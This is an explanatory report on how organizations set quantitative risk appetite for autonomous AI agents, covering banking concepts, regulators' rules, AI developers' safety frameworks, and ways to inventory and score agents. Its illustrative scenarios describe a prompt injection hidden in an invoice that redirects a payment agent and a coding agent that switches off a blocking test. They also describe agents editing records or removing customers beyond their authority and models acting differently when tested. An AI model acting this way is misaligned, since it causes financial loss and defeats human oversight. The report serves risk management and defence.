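# How organizations set a quantitative risk appetite for deploying autonomous AI agents

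## What risk appetite means and why AI agents strain it

A risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organization chooses to take in pursuit of its aims. Banks, insurers and investment funds write theirs down, and many put part of it in numbers, such as a sum they are willing to lose or a probability of loss they will not exceed. Companies now face the same choice over AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan steps and act through software tools, with some or no human approval. An agent may be able to issue refunds as well as answer customers, or pay invoices as well as read them. It can lose money, leak data or break the law. The organization has to decide how much of that risk to accept and how it will know when the risk exceeds that limit.

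### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from banking. The standard definitions are in the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Board, an international body that coordinates financial supervision, wrote them partly because the same terms had different meanings across countries and even within firms.

*Risk capacity* is the most risk an institution can take on with its present resources before it breaches a constraint, such as a capital rule or an obligation to its customers. *Risk appetite* is the total level and the types of risk, within that capacity, that the institution is willing to assume to carry out its business plan. The *risk appetite statement* puts this in writing, using numbers where possible and words for matters like reputation. *Risk limits* divide the total among business lines, legal entities and kinds of risk. The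 *risk profile* is an assessment of the institution's risk at a given moment, both before and after accounting for its safeguards.

Capacity and profile are estimates of fact, while appetite is a decision. Capacity also depends on more than money. The Board counts technical infrastructure, risk management capabilities and expertise among the constraints, so even a company with ample cash has less capacity for agents if nobody there can read their logs.

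The Singapore bank DBS divides its total risk appetite into smaller limits. According to *Risk management*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, the board sets the appetite and the bank measures it in capital, the money that absorbs losses. DBS keeps some capital back as headroom and allocates the rest to business units such as consumer banking and institutional banking. Within each unit it tracks credit, market and operational risk separately. It also sets finer triggers and limits, for credit risk to stop loans from piling up in one sector or country, and for market risk by business unit, location and, where applicable, trading desk.

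Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It accounts for 11 percent of DBS's risk-weighted assets, the measure on which capital requirements rest, and 21 percent of those in consumer banking and wealth management. At the finest level, however, DBS sets limits for credit and market risk but manages operational, technology and reputational risks through "policies and standards". Most of what an AI agent can do wrong falls under operational and technology risk, which DBS quantifies in less detail than credit and market risk.

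The Board avoids the term "risk tolerance" for clarity, because authors use it in slightly different senses. In this report, it means only the numerical maximum for one kind of risk, usually the probability of a given loss in a year. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has a tolerance of this form for operational risk. The probability that operational risks cause gains and losses totalling 1 billion kroner or more over twelve months must be less than 20 percent. Gains count because a mistaken trade is an operational failure even if it makes money.

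Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Annual report 2025* reports that the year's 178 unwanted incidents totalled an estimated 142 million kroner and that estimated exposure stayed within the limit throughout. The low total alone is weak evidence that exposure was within the limit, because even if the true probability of a billion-krone total were exactly 20 percent, four years in five would pass without one. The claim to be within tolerance therefore depends on the quality of the exposure estimate, which a reader of the annual report cannot check from the incident count.

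Losses also arrive late, so managers watch other measurements in the meantime. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a measurement meant to show, before a loss occurs, that a risk is rising. A *key control indicator* (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works. Aryza's *What do we mean by Key Risk Indicators*, a software vendor's guide, gives turnover among directors and senior managers as an indicator for the risk of losing key staff. For an agent that pays invoices, a KRI might be the share of payments going to bank accounts the company has never paid before. A KCI might be the share of forged test invoices that human reviewers catch.

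### Who does what

Organizations usually have separate people run the business, oversee its risk and audit the arrangement. Risk managers call this the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised its account of the model in July 2026, and The IIA's *Statements of Position* names the board as the main audience for that account. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), managers own the risk in their daily work, and specialist risk staff advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors give independent assurance on the whole arrangement and make no management decisions.

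For a refund agent, the customer service department is responsible for wrong refunds. The risk function checks the department's figures against the limit, and the auditors check that those figures are right. The Financial Stability Board also wants the framework to cover activities outside the firm's direct control, including those of outsourcing suppliers. For agents, these will often include the activities of the company that supplies the model.

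The board of directors approves the statement after the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help develop it. In some firms the board only "receives" or "notes" the document. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors tend to understand the statement better when they have to approve it, and advised supervisors to check minutes for signs of a "rubber stamp".

### Agents, loss of control and misuse

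Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, have made the fullest attempt to apply this banking framework to agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes an agent as a model in a loop with tools. The agent observes, plans and acts over many steps, and people review its work late or only in part. Its actions may include moving funds, sending messages, editing records and running code.

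One of the two kinds of failure that matter most is *loss of control*, which means that an agent acts outside its authority, or that its operators cannot notice, stop or reverse what it does in time. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a finance department asks its invoice agent to clear a backlog. Some payments fail because supplier records are out of date, so the agent edits the bank details without authorization and sends the money. Staff discover this a week later.

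*Misuse* means that a person, inside or outside the organization, gets an agent to do harm. An employee might have the same agent pay a shell company. An outsider might send an invoice with white text on a white background that tells the agent to mark the bill as approved. In a *prompt injection* like this one, the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if they came from its user. The two categories overlap, since an agent that obeys the hidden text is also acting outside its authority, but they have different causes and different measurements would reveal them.

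### What agents change

The most obvious difference is speed. A credit model produces a number that somebody then uses, and there is usually time to review the number and undo a mistake before it causes a loss. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an agent's output is already an action. An agent that misreads the refund policy can make thousands of bad refunds overnight, while a clerk who makes the same mistake makes a few dozen before a supervisor notices.

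Nagaraj and Lee put the effect of late review into a formula. If *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step and *T* is the number of steps before anyone looks, the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

When *h* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure is 1 percent over ten steps, 9.5 percent over a hundred and 63 percent over a thousand. This growth is slower than proportional, since two hundred steps give 18.1 percent, a little less than double the figure for a hundred. Nagaraj and Lee mistakenly describe it as faster, but they are right that a company that reviews its agent less often takes more risk even if the agent is no worse. The formula treats steps as independent, but an agent that has gone wrong at step 40 may well keep going wrong at step 41.

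Many agents also run on the same underlying model, so a single fault can make them all fail together, a risk that organizations tend to overlook. Suppose a company has a hundred agents, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If they fail independently, the company should expect about one failure a year, and it can ignore the chance that all hundred fail together. If every failure comes from a single fault in the shared model, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance of a hundred failures at once and a 99 percent chance of none. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and a company that could survive the first case might not survive the second. Nagaraj and Lee prove, in their mathematical model, that enlarging such a fleet never brings the shared part of the risk below a certain floor. They chose their parameters for illustration and leave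 open how to estimate real values, so the result doesn't show how large the risk is in practice.

An agent can also cause harm through a sequence of actions that were each permitted. For example, an agent that is allowed to open customer files and write to couriers might settle a delivery query by sending a courier the customer's entire file. A check on each action would pass both. Nagaraj and Lee therefore use the *episode*, one bounded interaction such as a customer session, as their unit and count the harm at the end of it. They add that agents often have access that nobody uses in ordinary operation but that an attacker can exploit. This makes an agent's normal behavior a poor guide to what it could reach.

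When a company rents its model, the supplier can also change the agent by updating that model. An agent tested in March may behave differently in June, even though the invoices, instructions and permissions are the same, and the test results would no longer apply. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, and Nagaraj and Lee find no counterpart to this problem in banking.

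### Why credit risk is an easier case

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank then fails to recover, and the amount outstanding. A 2 percent chance of default on $100,000, with 40 percent of it unrecoverable, gives an expected loss of $800. Banks can put some trust in these numbers because they have long records of who repaid. DBS, for example, builds most of its credit rating models on its own loss data.

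Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar formula for agents, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity after any recovery and by its *blast radius*, the number of records, accounts or dollars the action can reach. Each term is harder to estimate than its banking counterpart. Harmful actions are rare, so there is little data on them. Attackers also study the defences and change their methods, so last year's frequency may be a poor guide to next year's.

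The chance of harm and its cost also rise together. Suppose that in nine sessions out of ten an agent has a 1 percent chance of a harmful action costing $1,000, and that in the tenth an attacker raises the chance to 10 percent and the cost to $10,000. The expected loss is $109 a session. An analyst who averages the chances (1.9 percent) and the costs ($1,900) separately and then multiplies them gets about $36, a third of the true figure. In derivatives, bankers call this pattern wrong-way risk.

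Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent of bank capital, because no reserve can recall a leaked dataset. That seems too strong for the company's own losses, since a reserve can cover fines and compensation. But it is right for the people whose data has leaked, and a risk appetite stated only in money will leave out their loss.

Few of these problems are entirely new in operational risk. Fraudsters adapted to controls long before AI agents existed. Of the nine significant incidents at Norges Bank Investment Management in 2025, five were failures of IT systems and one began with an outside cloud provider. Nagaraj and Lee themselves think that the methods banks use for rare, severe operational losses suit agents better than the credit formulas do. With agents, the old problems occur together and develop faster, and organizations have less history on which to base a quantitative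 risk appetite.

Even the companies that build the models rarely set such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' safety policies, found few quantitative thresholds for risk indicators.

Producing a figure for an agent is easier than making sure the figure guides a decision, rather than justifies one already made. The invoice agent's owners could report that 99.9 percent of its payments drew no complaint, but that figure would hardly move if fraud doubled, because a fraudster who receives a payment does not complain. They could instead run a *seeded test*, planting forty forged invoices each month and counting how many the agent pays. If the count rose from three to twelve after a model update, the test would reveal a change that the complaint rate would have hidden. The head of finance can also decide beforehand that the agent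 loses its authority to pay without a human signature if the count reaches five.

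## What regulators ask for and what organizations have published

Few rules require a company to put its appetite for agent risk into numbers. Financial regulators increasingly expect boards to decide how much AI risk to accept, but they usually let the institution set the amount and often let it choose whether to use a figure. AI developers have published policies on the risks they will not accept, and most of those policies are also qualitative.

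### Singapore

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. According to Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026), MAS expects the board and senior management to set a clear risk appetite, frameworks, policies and procedures, and to establish who is accountable for what. None of the main expectations MAS announced requires a figure. Institutions may tailor their approach to their own risk profile, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Guidelines of this kind are not law, and an institution commits no offence by departing from them, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the institution is.

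The guidelines cover agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. The draft that MAS put out for consultation in November 2025 excluded tools that only follow predefined rules. It would therefore cover an agent that reads a complaint and decides what to refund, but not a script that refunds every order under $20. Institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a supplier's model update makes a bank's agent worse, the bank still has to decide whether the agent is within its risk appetite.

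The guidelines take effect in two stages. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. In the draft, the life-cycle controls included testing, human oversight, post-deployment monitoring and change management. A board could therefore approve its risk appetite a year before the bank must have the controls that would show whether its agents are within it. A bank that works to the two deadlines separately will have to base its first risk appetite largely on judgment.

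According to *Singapore*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, MAS's draft would have institutions rate each use of AI on at least its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, once before safeguards and once after. They would also need a procedure for retiring AI that exceeds their risk tolerance. The draft did not specify what form that tolerance should take, but the procedure would be hard to follow without something measurable. If a bank's tolerance for its payment agent is "low", the agent's owner and the risk department could disagree about whether twelve wrong payments are enough to retire it.

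A consortium of 24 members, including DBS, Standard Chartered and the asset manager BlackRock, has written more practical advice, which MAS published in March 2026 under the name Project MindForge. It includes a 26-page executive handbook and a 173-page implementation handbook, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*. The law firm Linklaters lists the 17 topics in the executive handbook. One is integrating AI risks into the institution's existing risk framework and risk appetite, so the consortium does not treat AI as needing a separate risk appetite. Others include an inventory of AI uses, metrics for each use and contingency plans drawn up before deployment.

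The consortium also advises institutions to scale their governance to the nature of their business, the extent of their AI use and their risk appetite. A bank that has agreed to accept more risk can therefore justify lighter controls. If a bank describes its appetite only with an adjective such as "low", it can justify almost any controls.

Regulators are still preparing guidance specifically for agents. MAS intends to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, so some banks will set their first appetite before they know what MAS will add. In the meantime, MAS is working with financial firms on a framework of safeguards for agents, according to Lim's *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026). Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA, the infocomm and media regulator, wrote for organizations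 generally, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board called for tighter controls on agents and warned that their risks can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

### Europe, Australia and the United States

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a number, though only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness. Article 9 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must reduce the risk until what remains after safeguards "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no acceptable level, but the same article requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic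 thresholds". For example, the provider of a hiring agent might have to write down before testing that the agent may wrongly reject at most 2 percent of qualified applicants, a figure the provider would choose itself.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Most agents that pay invoices or answer customers would fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

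A separate part of the Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories commit to defining tiers for each systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole, and to explaining which tiers they consider acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, but developers need not estimate how likely the model is to cause harm. A company that rents the model cannot derive its own risk tolerance from these tiers, because the chance of harm also depends on which tools and accounts the company gives the agent.

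UK financial regulators have mostly relied on rules that predate agents. The Financial Conduct Authority plans no extra rules for AI, as the blogger quintona points out. Yet firms told it and the Bank of England in 2024 that 55 percent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, expects the boards of banks with approved internal models to set an appetite for model risk, with measures such as limits on how staff use models. This guidance covers models in general, and quintona's *Agent Risk Management* treats it as a useful parallel for agents rather than a framework for them. For public bodies, the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* makes senior leaders responsible for setting risk appetite and tolerance levels.

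Australia's prudential regulator is stricter about the form a risk appetite must take. Its standard CPS 220 requires banks and insurers to have a risk appetite statement approved by the board. For each material risk, the statement must set a limit on how much the institution is willing to accept. The standard does not mention agents, but an institution whose agents move enough money to create a material risk would have to set a limit for that risk.

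Both countries also require financial institutions to set numerical limits on disruption. UK banks and insurers must state the longest interruption they could tolerate in each important service. Under another Australian standard, CPS 230, institutions set a maximum outage and a maximum loss of data for each critical operation. These are among the firmest numerical requirements that apply to agents, but they don't capture most agent failures. For example, if a bank tolerates a four-hour outage in its payments service, an agent that sends payments to the wrong accounts for six hours without going offline does not breach that limit.

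The outage limit may even discourage staff from stopping the agent, because the outage begins when they switch it off. A bank that lets an agent run an important service therefore needs a second limit, on how long the agent may act wrongly before somebody stops it. It also needs a way to run the service without the agent, so that staff do not have to breach one limit to meet the other.

US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI from it. Banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their general duties, but the guidance gives them no standard specific to agents. Many US organizations outside banking use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the framework, each organization determines and documents its own risk tolerances, and NIST deliberately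 prescribes none.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have extended the NIST framework to agents in their *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. The compliance company Speeki says in its blog post *Mapping your AI risk landscape* that the profile gives high priority to documenting an agent's intended purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the metrics for judging its performance. The profile also distinguishes eight categories of risk to assess at that stage. This work has to come before any number is set, because a failure rate of one in a thousand means little until the organization has decided what the agent is for and which results count as failures.

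| Rule or standard | What the organization sets | Is a number required? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore: MAS guidelines | A risk appetite that covers AI, including agents | The institution decides |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Acceptable remaining risk and thresholds for tests | Yes, for tests; the provider chooses it |
| EU: code of practice for general-purpose models | Measurable tiers for each systemic risk | Not a probability of harm |
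| UK: model-risk principles for banks | An appetite for model risk | Measures and limits, which the board chooses |
| UK: operational resilience rules | The longest tolerable disruption | Yes |
| Australia: CPS 220 | A maximum for each material risk | A limit, which the institution chooses |
| Australia: CPS 230 | Maximum outage and data loss | Yes |
| US: NIST framework (voluntary) | Documented risk tolerances | No |

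### What AI developers have set

Companies that build AI models have a longer record of publishing the risks they will not accept. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many of them promised to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of control over a model. These harms are far more severe than an agent issuing a wrong refund, but the frameworks are useful precedents because the companies had to decide in advance which measurements would make them stop.

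For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored most criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others then checked the results for consistency. The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent.

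The researchers acknowledge that the low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, so they also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54 percent overall, with 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent in the part that covers risk tolerances and indicators. A developer can therefore learn more from its competitors about governance than about how much risk to accept.

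All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. None published probabilities or severity scores for the risks they had identified. The researchers also found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", because most companies described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take.

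The scores measure what the companies published, so a company with strong unpublished practices would score badly, and one that set a threshold far too high could still earn credit for having one. SaferAI also helped write one of the twelve frameworks, which belongs to the Emirati company G42 and came third. These limitations don't undermine the finding about tolerances, because anyone can check whether a published policy contains a number.

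SaferAI's standard pairs each risk indicator with a control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a set level too, or the company pauses. A retail bank could use the same structure. If its agent gains the ability to pay new suppliers, human reviewers must catch at least 95 percent of forged test invoices, or the agent loses that ability. The bank would then have to explain why 95 percent is enough to keep its losses within the tolerance. According to SaferAI, risk modeling provides this explanation, and only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios of how harm would occur.

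OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is an exception to the general lack of numbers. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, one sign that a model has reached the "critical" level is that it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI could measure this, but it calls the sign a lagging indicator, and it would have been using the model for months by the time the measurement was complete. The framework also gives an earlier sign, a "superhuman research scientist agent", but attaches no number to it.

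xAI's framework of August 2025 contains figures of another kind. The company will deploy a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in its tests, such as requests for help with weapons. That may sound strict, but someone intent on misuse can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, twenty attempts would succeed at least once 64 percent of the time. xAI also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. Because the benchmark is designed to provoke lies, the rate in ordinary use should be lower. How much lower, and how often a lie would lead to harm, cannot be worked out from the threshold.

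Developers can also remove thresholds they have published. An earlier draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on what its models could do, but the final version omitted them. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the limits because of Grok 4, but the company gave outsiders no way to rule that out. SaferAI argues that developers should publish a record of changes, with reasons, so that outsiders can check for this.

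### Anthropic's revised commitment

Anthropic made a more consequential change in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

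The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little to reduce a risk that several companies create, and the company that pauses may lose its influence over the others. Anthropic also explained the change publicly, so the complaint about unexplained revisions does not apply.

The objection is that this reasoning makes the acceptable level of risk depend on what competitors do. SaferAI had already found several developers measuring risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Each company could justify taking more risk by pointing to the others, without any of them having decided that the higher risk was acceptable. A unilateral commitment is also most useful when it is hard to keep, so outsiders should not rely on one that the company expects to abandon at that point.

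A company that deploys agents has less reason to make this argument. If a retailer revokes its refund agent's authority, the agent's wrong refunds stop, whatever other retailers do. The retailer may lose some business to faster competitors, but its board can weigh that loss when it sets the threshold. If the board later wants to change the threshold, it is better to do so before a breach, in writing, and with the approval of someone who does not benefit from keeping the agent running.

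California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models they use internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. SaferAI notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes a precise promise more credible but also more expensive to break, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to write "may consider pausing" instead of "will pause". SaferAI found similarly hedged language in most of the frameworks.

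### Companies that deploy agents

Outside researchers have paid much less attention to the companies that deploy agents. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) argue that these companies expose other people to risk when they decide an agent's default autonomy and safeguards. They add that this exposure is separate from how well a company measures its own risk. For example, a bank could accurately report that its agents cost it very little while its customers bore most of the harm.

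Published risk appetite statements that contain figures usually cover operational risk as a whole. Under the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund's 20 percent tolerance, for example, an agent's mistaken trade would count the same as an employee's.

A single total of this kind can hide a large change. Suppose a fund with the same 20 percent tolerance estimates its probability at 8 percent, then deploys agents that raise it to 15 percent. The fund can still state in its annual report that it is within its tolerance. But the agents now account for nearly half of its risk, and the board never decided whether to use its remaining tolerance this way.

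## Listing the agents and the ways they could cause harm

A board cannot decide how much of its risk tolerance to use on agents until it knows which agents the organization has. The organization therefore needs to list its agents first, then write down how each one could cause a loss.

### Finding the agents

Many organizations run agents they don't know about. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Although 68 percent were highly confident that they could see their agents, 82 percent had discovered an unknown one in the past year. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal scripts (51 percent) and on language-model platforms where staff build their own assistants (47 percent), followed by purchased software with built-in automation (40 percent). Only 21 percent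 had a formal process for retiring agents, and an agent that nobody retires can keep its passwords and permissions.

Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures may be too high. They are also hard to interpret, because a company that doesn't search for unknown agents won't find any. A board that hears that no unknown agents were found this quarter should ask how thoroughly the company searched.

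*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes automating the search for agents. Software scans the configuration files of a company's agents on a schedule and whenever they change. It records each agent's model, version, tools and instructions, and the other agents it relies on. An agent without a valid entry cannot run. This suits agents built by the company's own engineers. It would probably miss an agent that arrives in an update to the accounting software, or one that a marketing assistant sets up on a chatbot platform. To find those, the company has to ask suppliers and check expense claims and login records.

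Agents in bought software are also harder to observe and control. The agent framework from Singapore's regulator IMDA gives the example of the drug company MSD, which by default confines these agents to the product they came with. They can act on MSD's other data and systems only if somebody decides to allow it.

Each entry should list the agent's owner, tools, data, permissions and number of actions per year. IMDA adds that a central system should give each agent its own identity and link that identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. If an agent uses an employee's login instead, no one can tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee acted.

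Consider an invented retailer with three kinds of agents, all running on the same rented model.

| | Refund agents | Payment agent | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of finance | Head of engineering |
| Tools | Order records, courier tracking, refund system | Invoice inbox, public company register, supplier records, bank payments | Code store, test system, release system |
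| Data | Customers' names, addresses and purchases | Suppliers' contracts and bank details | Source code, and customer data in the live systems |
| Permissions | Approve or refuse refunds | Edit supplier records and pay invoices; a clerk approves payments the agent flags as unusual | Release changes that pass automated tests |
| Actions a year | 2,000,000 decisions averaging $40 | 20,000 supplier payments | 50,000 changes to live systems |

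The last row gives each agent's *exposure*, the amount of activity subject to risk. The refund agents decide on $80 million in refunds a year. At the same error rate, they would make 100 times as many mistakes as the payment agent, though a single wrong payment could cost far more than $40.

### What makes an agent riskier

IMDA lists factors that raise the impact of a failure and factors that raise its likelihood. Impact is higher if the agent works where errors have serious consequences, or if important business processes depend on it. It is also higher if the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, can change records as well as read them, has many actions to choose from, or does things that are hard to undo, such as emailing a customer.

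The likelihood of harm rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside systems. It also rises if an outside company provides or operates the agent, or if several agents interact in complex ways.

An agent that reads the web can pick up an attacker's instructions there and can also send data out. Access to outside systems can therefore create wrong-way risk, in which the likelihood and severity of harm rise together.

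IMDA separates what an agent is able to do from how much it decides for itself, and describes four levels of human involvement:

1. The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
2. The agent and a person work together. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time.
3. The agent operates and needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, such as for payments above a set amount.
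4. The agent operates without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

The retailer's payment agent is at the third level, and its refund and coding agents are at the fourth. Moving the coding agents to the first level would require people to approve about 137 changes a day. People who approve that many requests tend to trust a system that has usually been right, a habit IMDA calls automation bias. The level in the inventory identifies who is supposed to object, but measuring how often they would object requires a seeded test.

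### Writing a scenario as a chain

"Fraud" and "access to sensitive data" are too vague to estimate. *Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023) recommends that a risk statement name the source, the event, the asset at risk and the consequence. For agents, it helps to add the safeguard that should have prevented the loss, because the company can test the safeguard. The retailer needs at least four of these statements, each tracing how a cause leads to a loss when a safeguard fails.

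The first is an error, in which the agent stays within its authority but gets the answer wrong. For example, a courier changes its tracking codes, and the refund agents start to read "label printed" as "parcel returned". They refund customers who still have the goods. The warehouse compares refunds with returned stock only at the end of the month. By then the agents have made about 167,000 decisions worth $6.7 million, which is roughly what the retailer would lose if every decision were a wrong refund.

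As an example of loss of control, suppose a manager asks a coding agent to release an urgent fix. An automated test keeps blocking the release, so the agent switches the test off without authorization. The monitoring system alerts staff when a test fails but not when one stops running. The fix charges customers twice, and engineers find out from complaints the next morning.

A small real case followed the same pattern. ASD (2026), the Australian cyber security agency, cited a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal.

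In the misuse chain, a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends the retailer an invoice containing hidden instructions for the payment agent to replace the supplier's bank details and treat the change as routine. The agent follows these instructions, and the clerk, who sees only what the agent flags, never sees the payment. The retailer learns of the theft when the real supplier asks for its money. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which a phishing email causes a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. To find such openings, IMDA suggests tracing every route that untrusted material can take through the system. Fraud by an employee needs its own chain because an employee already has access that an outsider has to steal.

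The common-cause chain begins when the supplier updates the model that all three kinds of agents use, and the new version more readily follows instructions it finds in documents. The retailer tests its agents only when its own engineers change them, so nobody tests this update. In the same week, dishonest refund claims, forged invoices and malicious text in outside code all succeed more often, and one small security team has to investigate them all. Narayanan and Nagaraj would have the company suspend every affected agent after an update until it passed its tests again. That would break the chain but also stop refunds, payments and software releases at the same time, unless staff could take over.

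Narayanan and Nagaraj also map which agents use one another's output, so that a failure in one blocks those that depend on it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees this result, so the simulation is not evidence of how far real failures spread. The retailer's agents don't use one another's output, so such a map would show no links between them. The retailer also has to record the model they share as a dependency.

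### Scoring the agents

A company with hundreds of agents cannot write careful chains for all of them at once, so it may score them first and start with the highest. Narayanan and Nagaraj use the formula

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

Here *I* is impact, from 1 for an agent that only looks up information to 10 for one that can trade or grant credit without human confirmation. *A* is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. *T* is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool scores 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The highest possible overall score is 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or more go in the top tier, and those below 15.2 go in the bottom tier.

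Suppose the retailer rates its payment agent 8 for impact. It rates autonomy 4, the level at which people see exceptions but not routine actions. The agent reads invoices (0.5) and the public company register (1), edits supplier records (2.5) and sends payments (5), so *T* is 9. The score is 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 9 = 22.8, which puts the agent in the middle tier. With similar judgments for the others, the retailer gets this ranking:

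| | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 9 | 5 | 8 | 30.2 | Top |
| Payment agent | 8 | 4 | 9 | 22.8 | Middle |
| Refund agents | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 11.6 | Bottom |

The refund agents rank last because one wrong refund costs about $40. The formula has no term for the number of decisions, so they would score 11.6 whether they made two thousand decisions a year or two million. Under the scheme, bottom-tier agents need only a check on the overall pattern of their outputs before release, while top-tier agents are also tested with simulated attacks.

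Adding tools can move an agent into a higher tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that it never can. Their proof shows only that tools add at most 8 points, too few to reach the middle tier on their own. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 scores 9 without tools and 17 with forty read-only tools, which moves it from the bottom tier to the middle.

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores single actions instead of whole agents. A person or a language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, autonomy and reversibility, in each relevant context. AURA then converts the weighted average to a score out of 100. In the sample bands, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 needs some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a person. In the paper's example, submitting personal data to an untrusted website scores 58, so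 the agent must first confirm the email address with its user and verify the user's identity.

An average can hide one extreme rating. If an action rates 0.1 on nine equally weighted dimensions and 1.0 on the tenth, it scores 19 and goes ahead. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, which would reveal the extreme rating, but the sample bands use only the average. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models can give different answers to equivalent questions, so the same action might fall into different bands if it were rated twice.

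According to IMDA, the software company Dayos assessed each type of IT request without a formula, by asking three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30 percent, and may not handle the remaining 10 percent. The method is easy to check, but one of its results looks doubtful. Dayos lets the agent handle requests for system access alone because the company can revoke access later, but revoking access does not recover data that somebody has already copied.

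### The case against multiplying ratings

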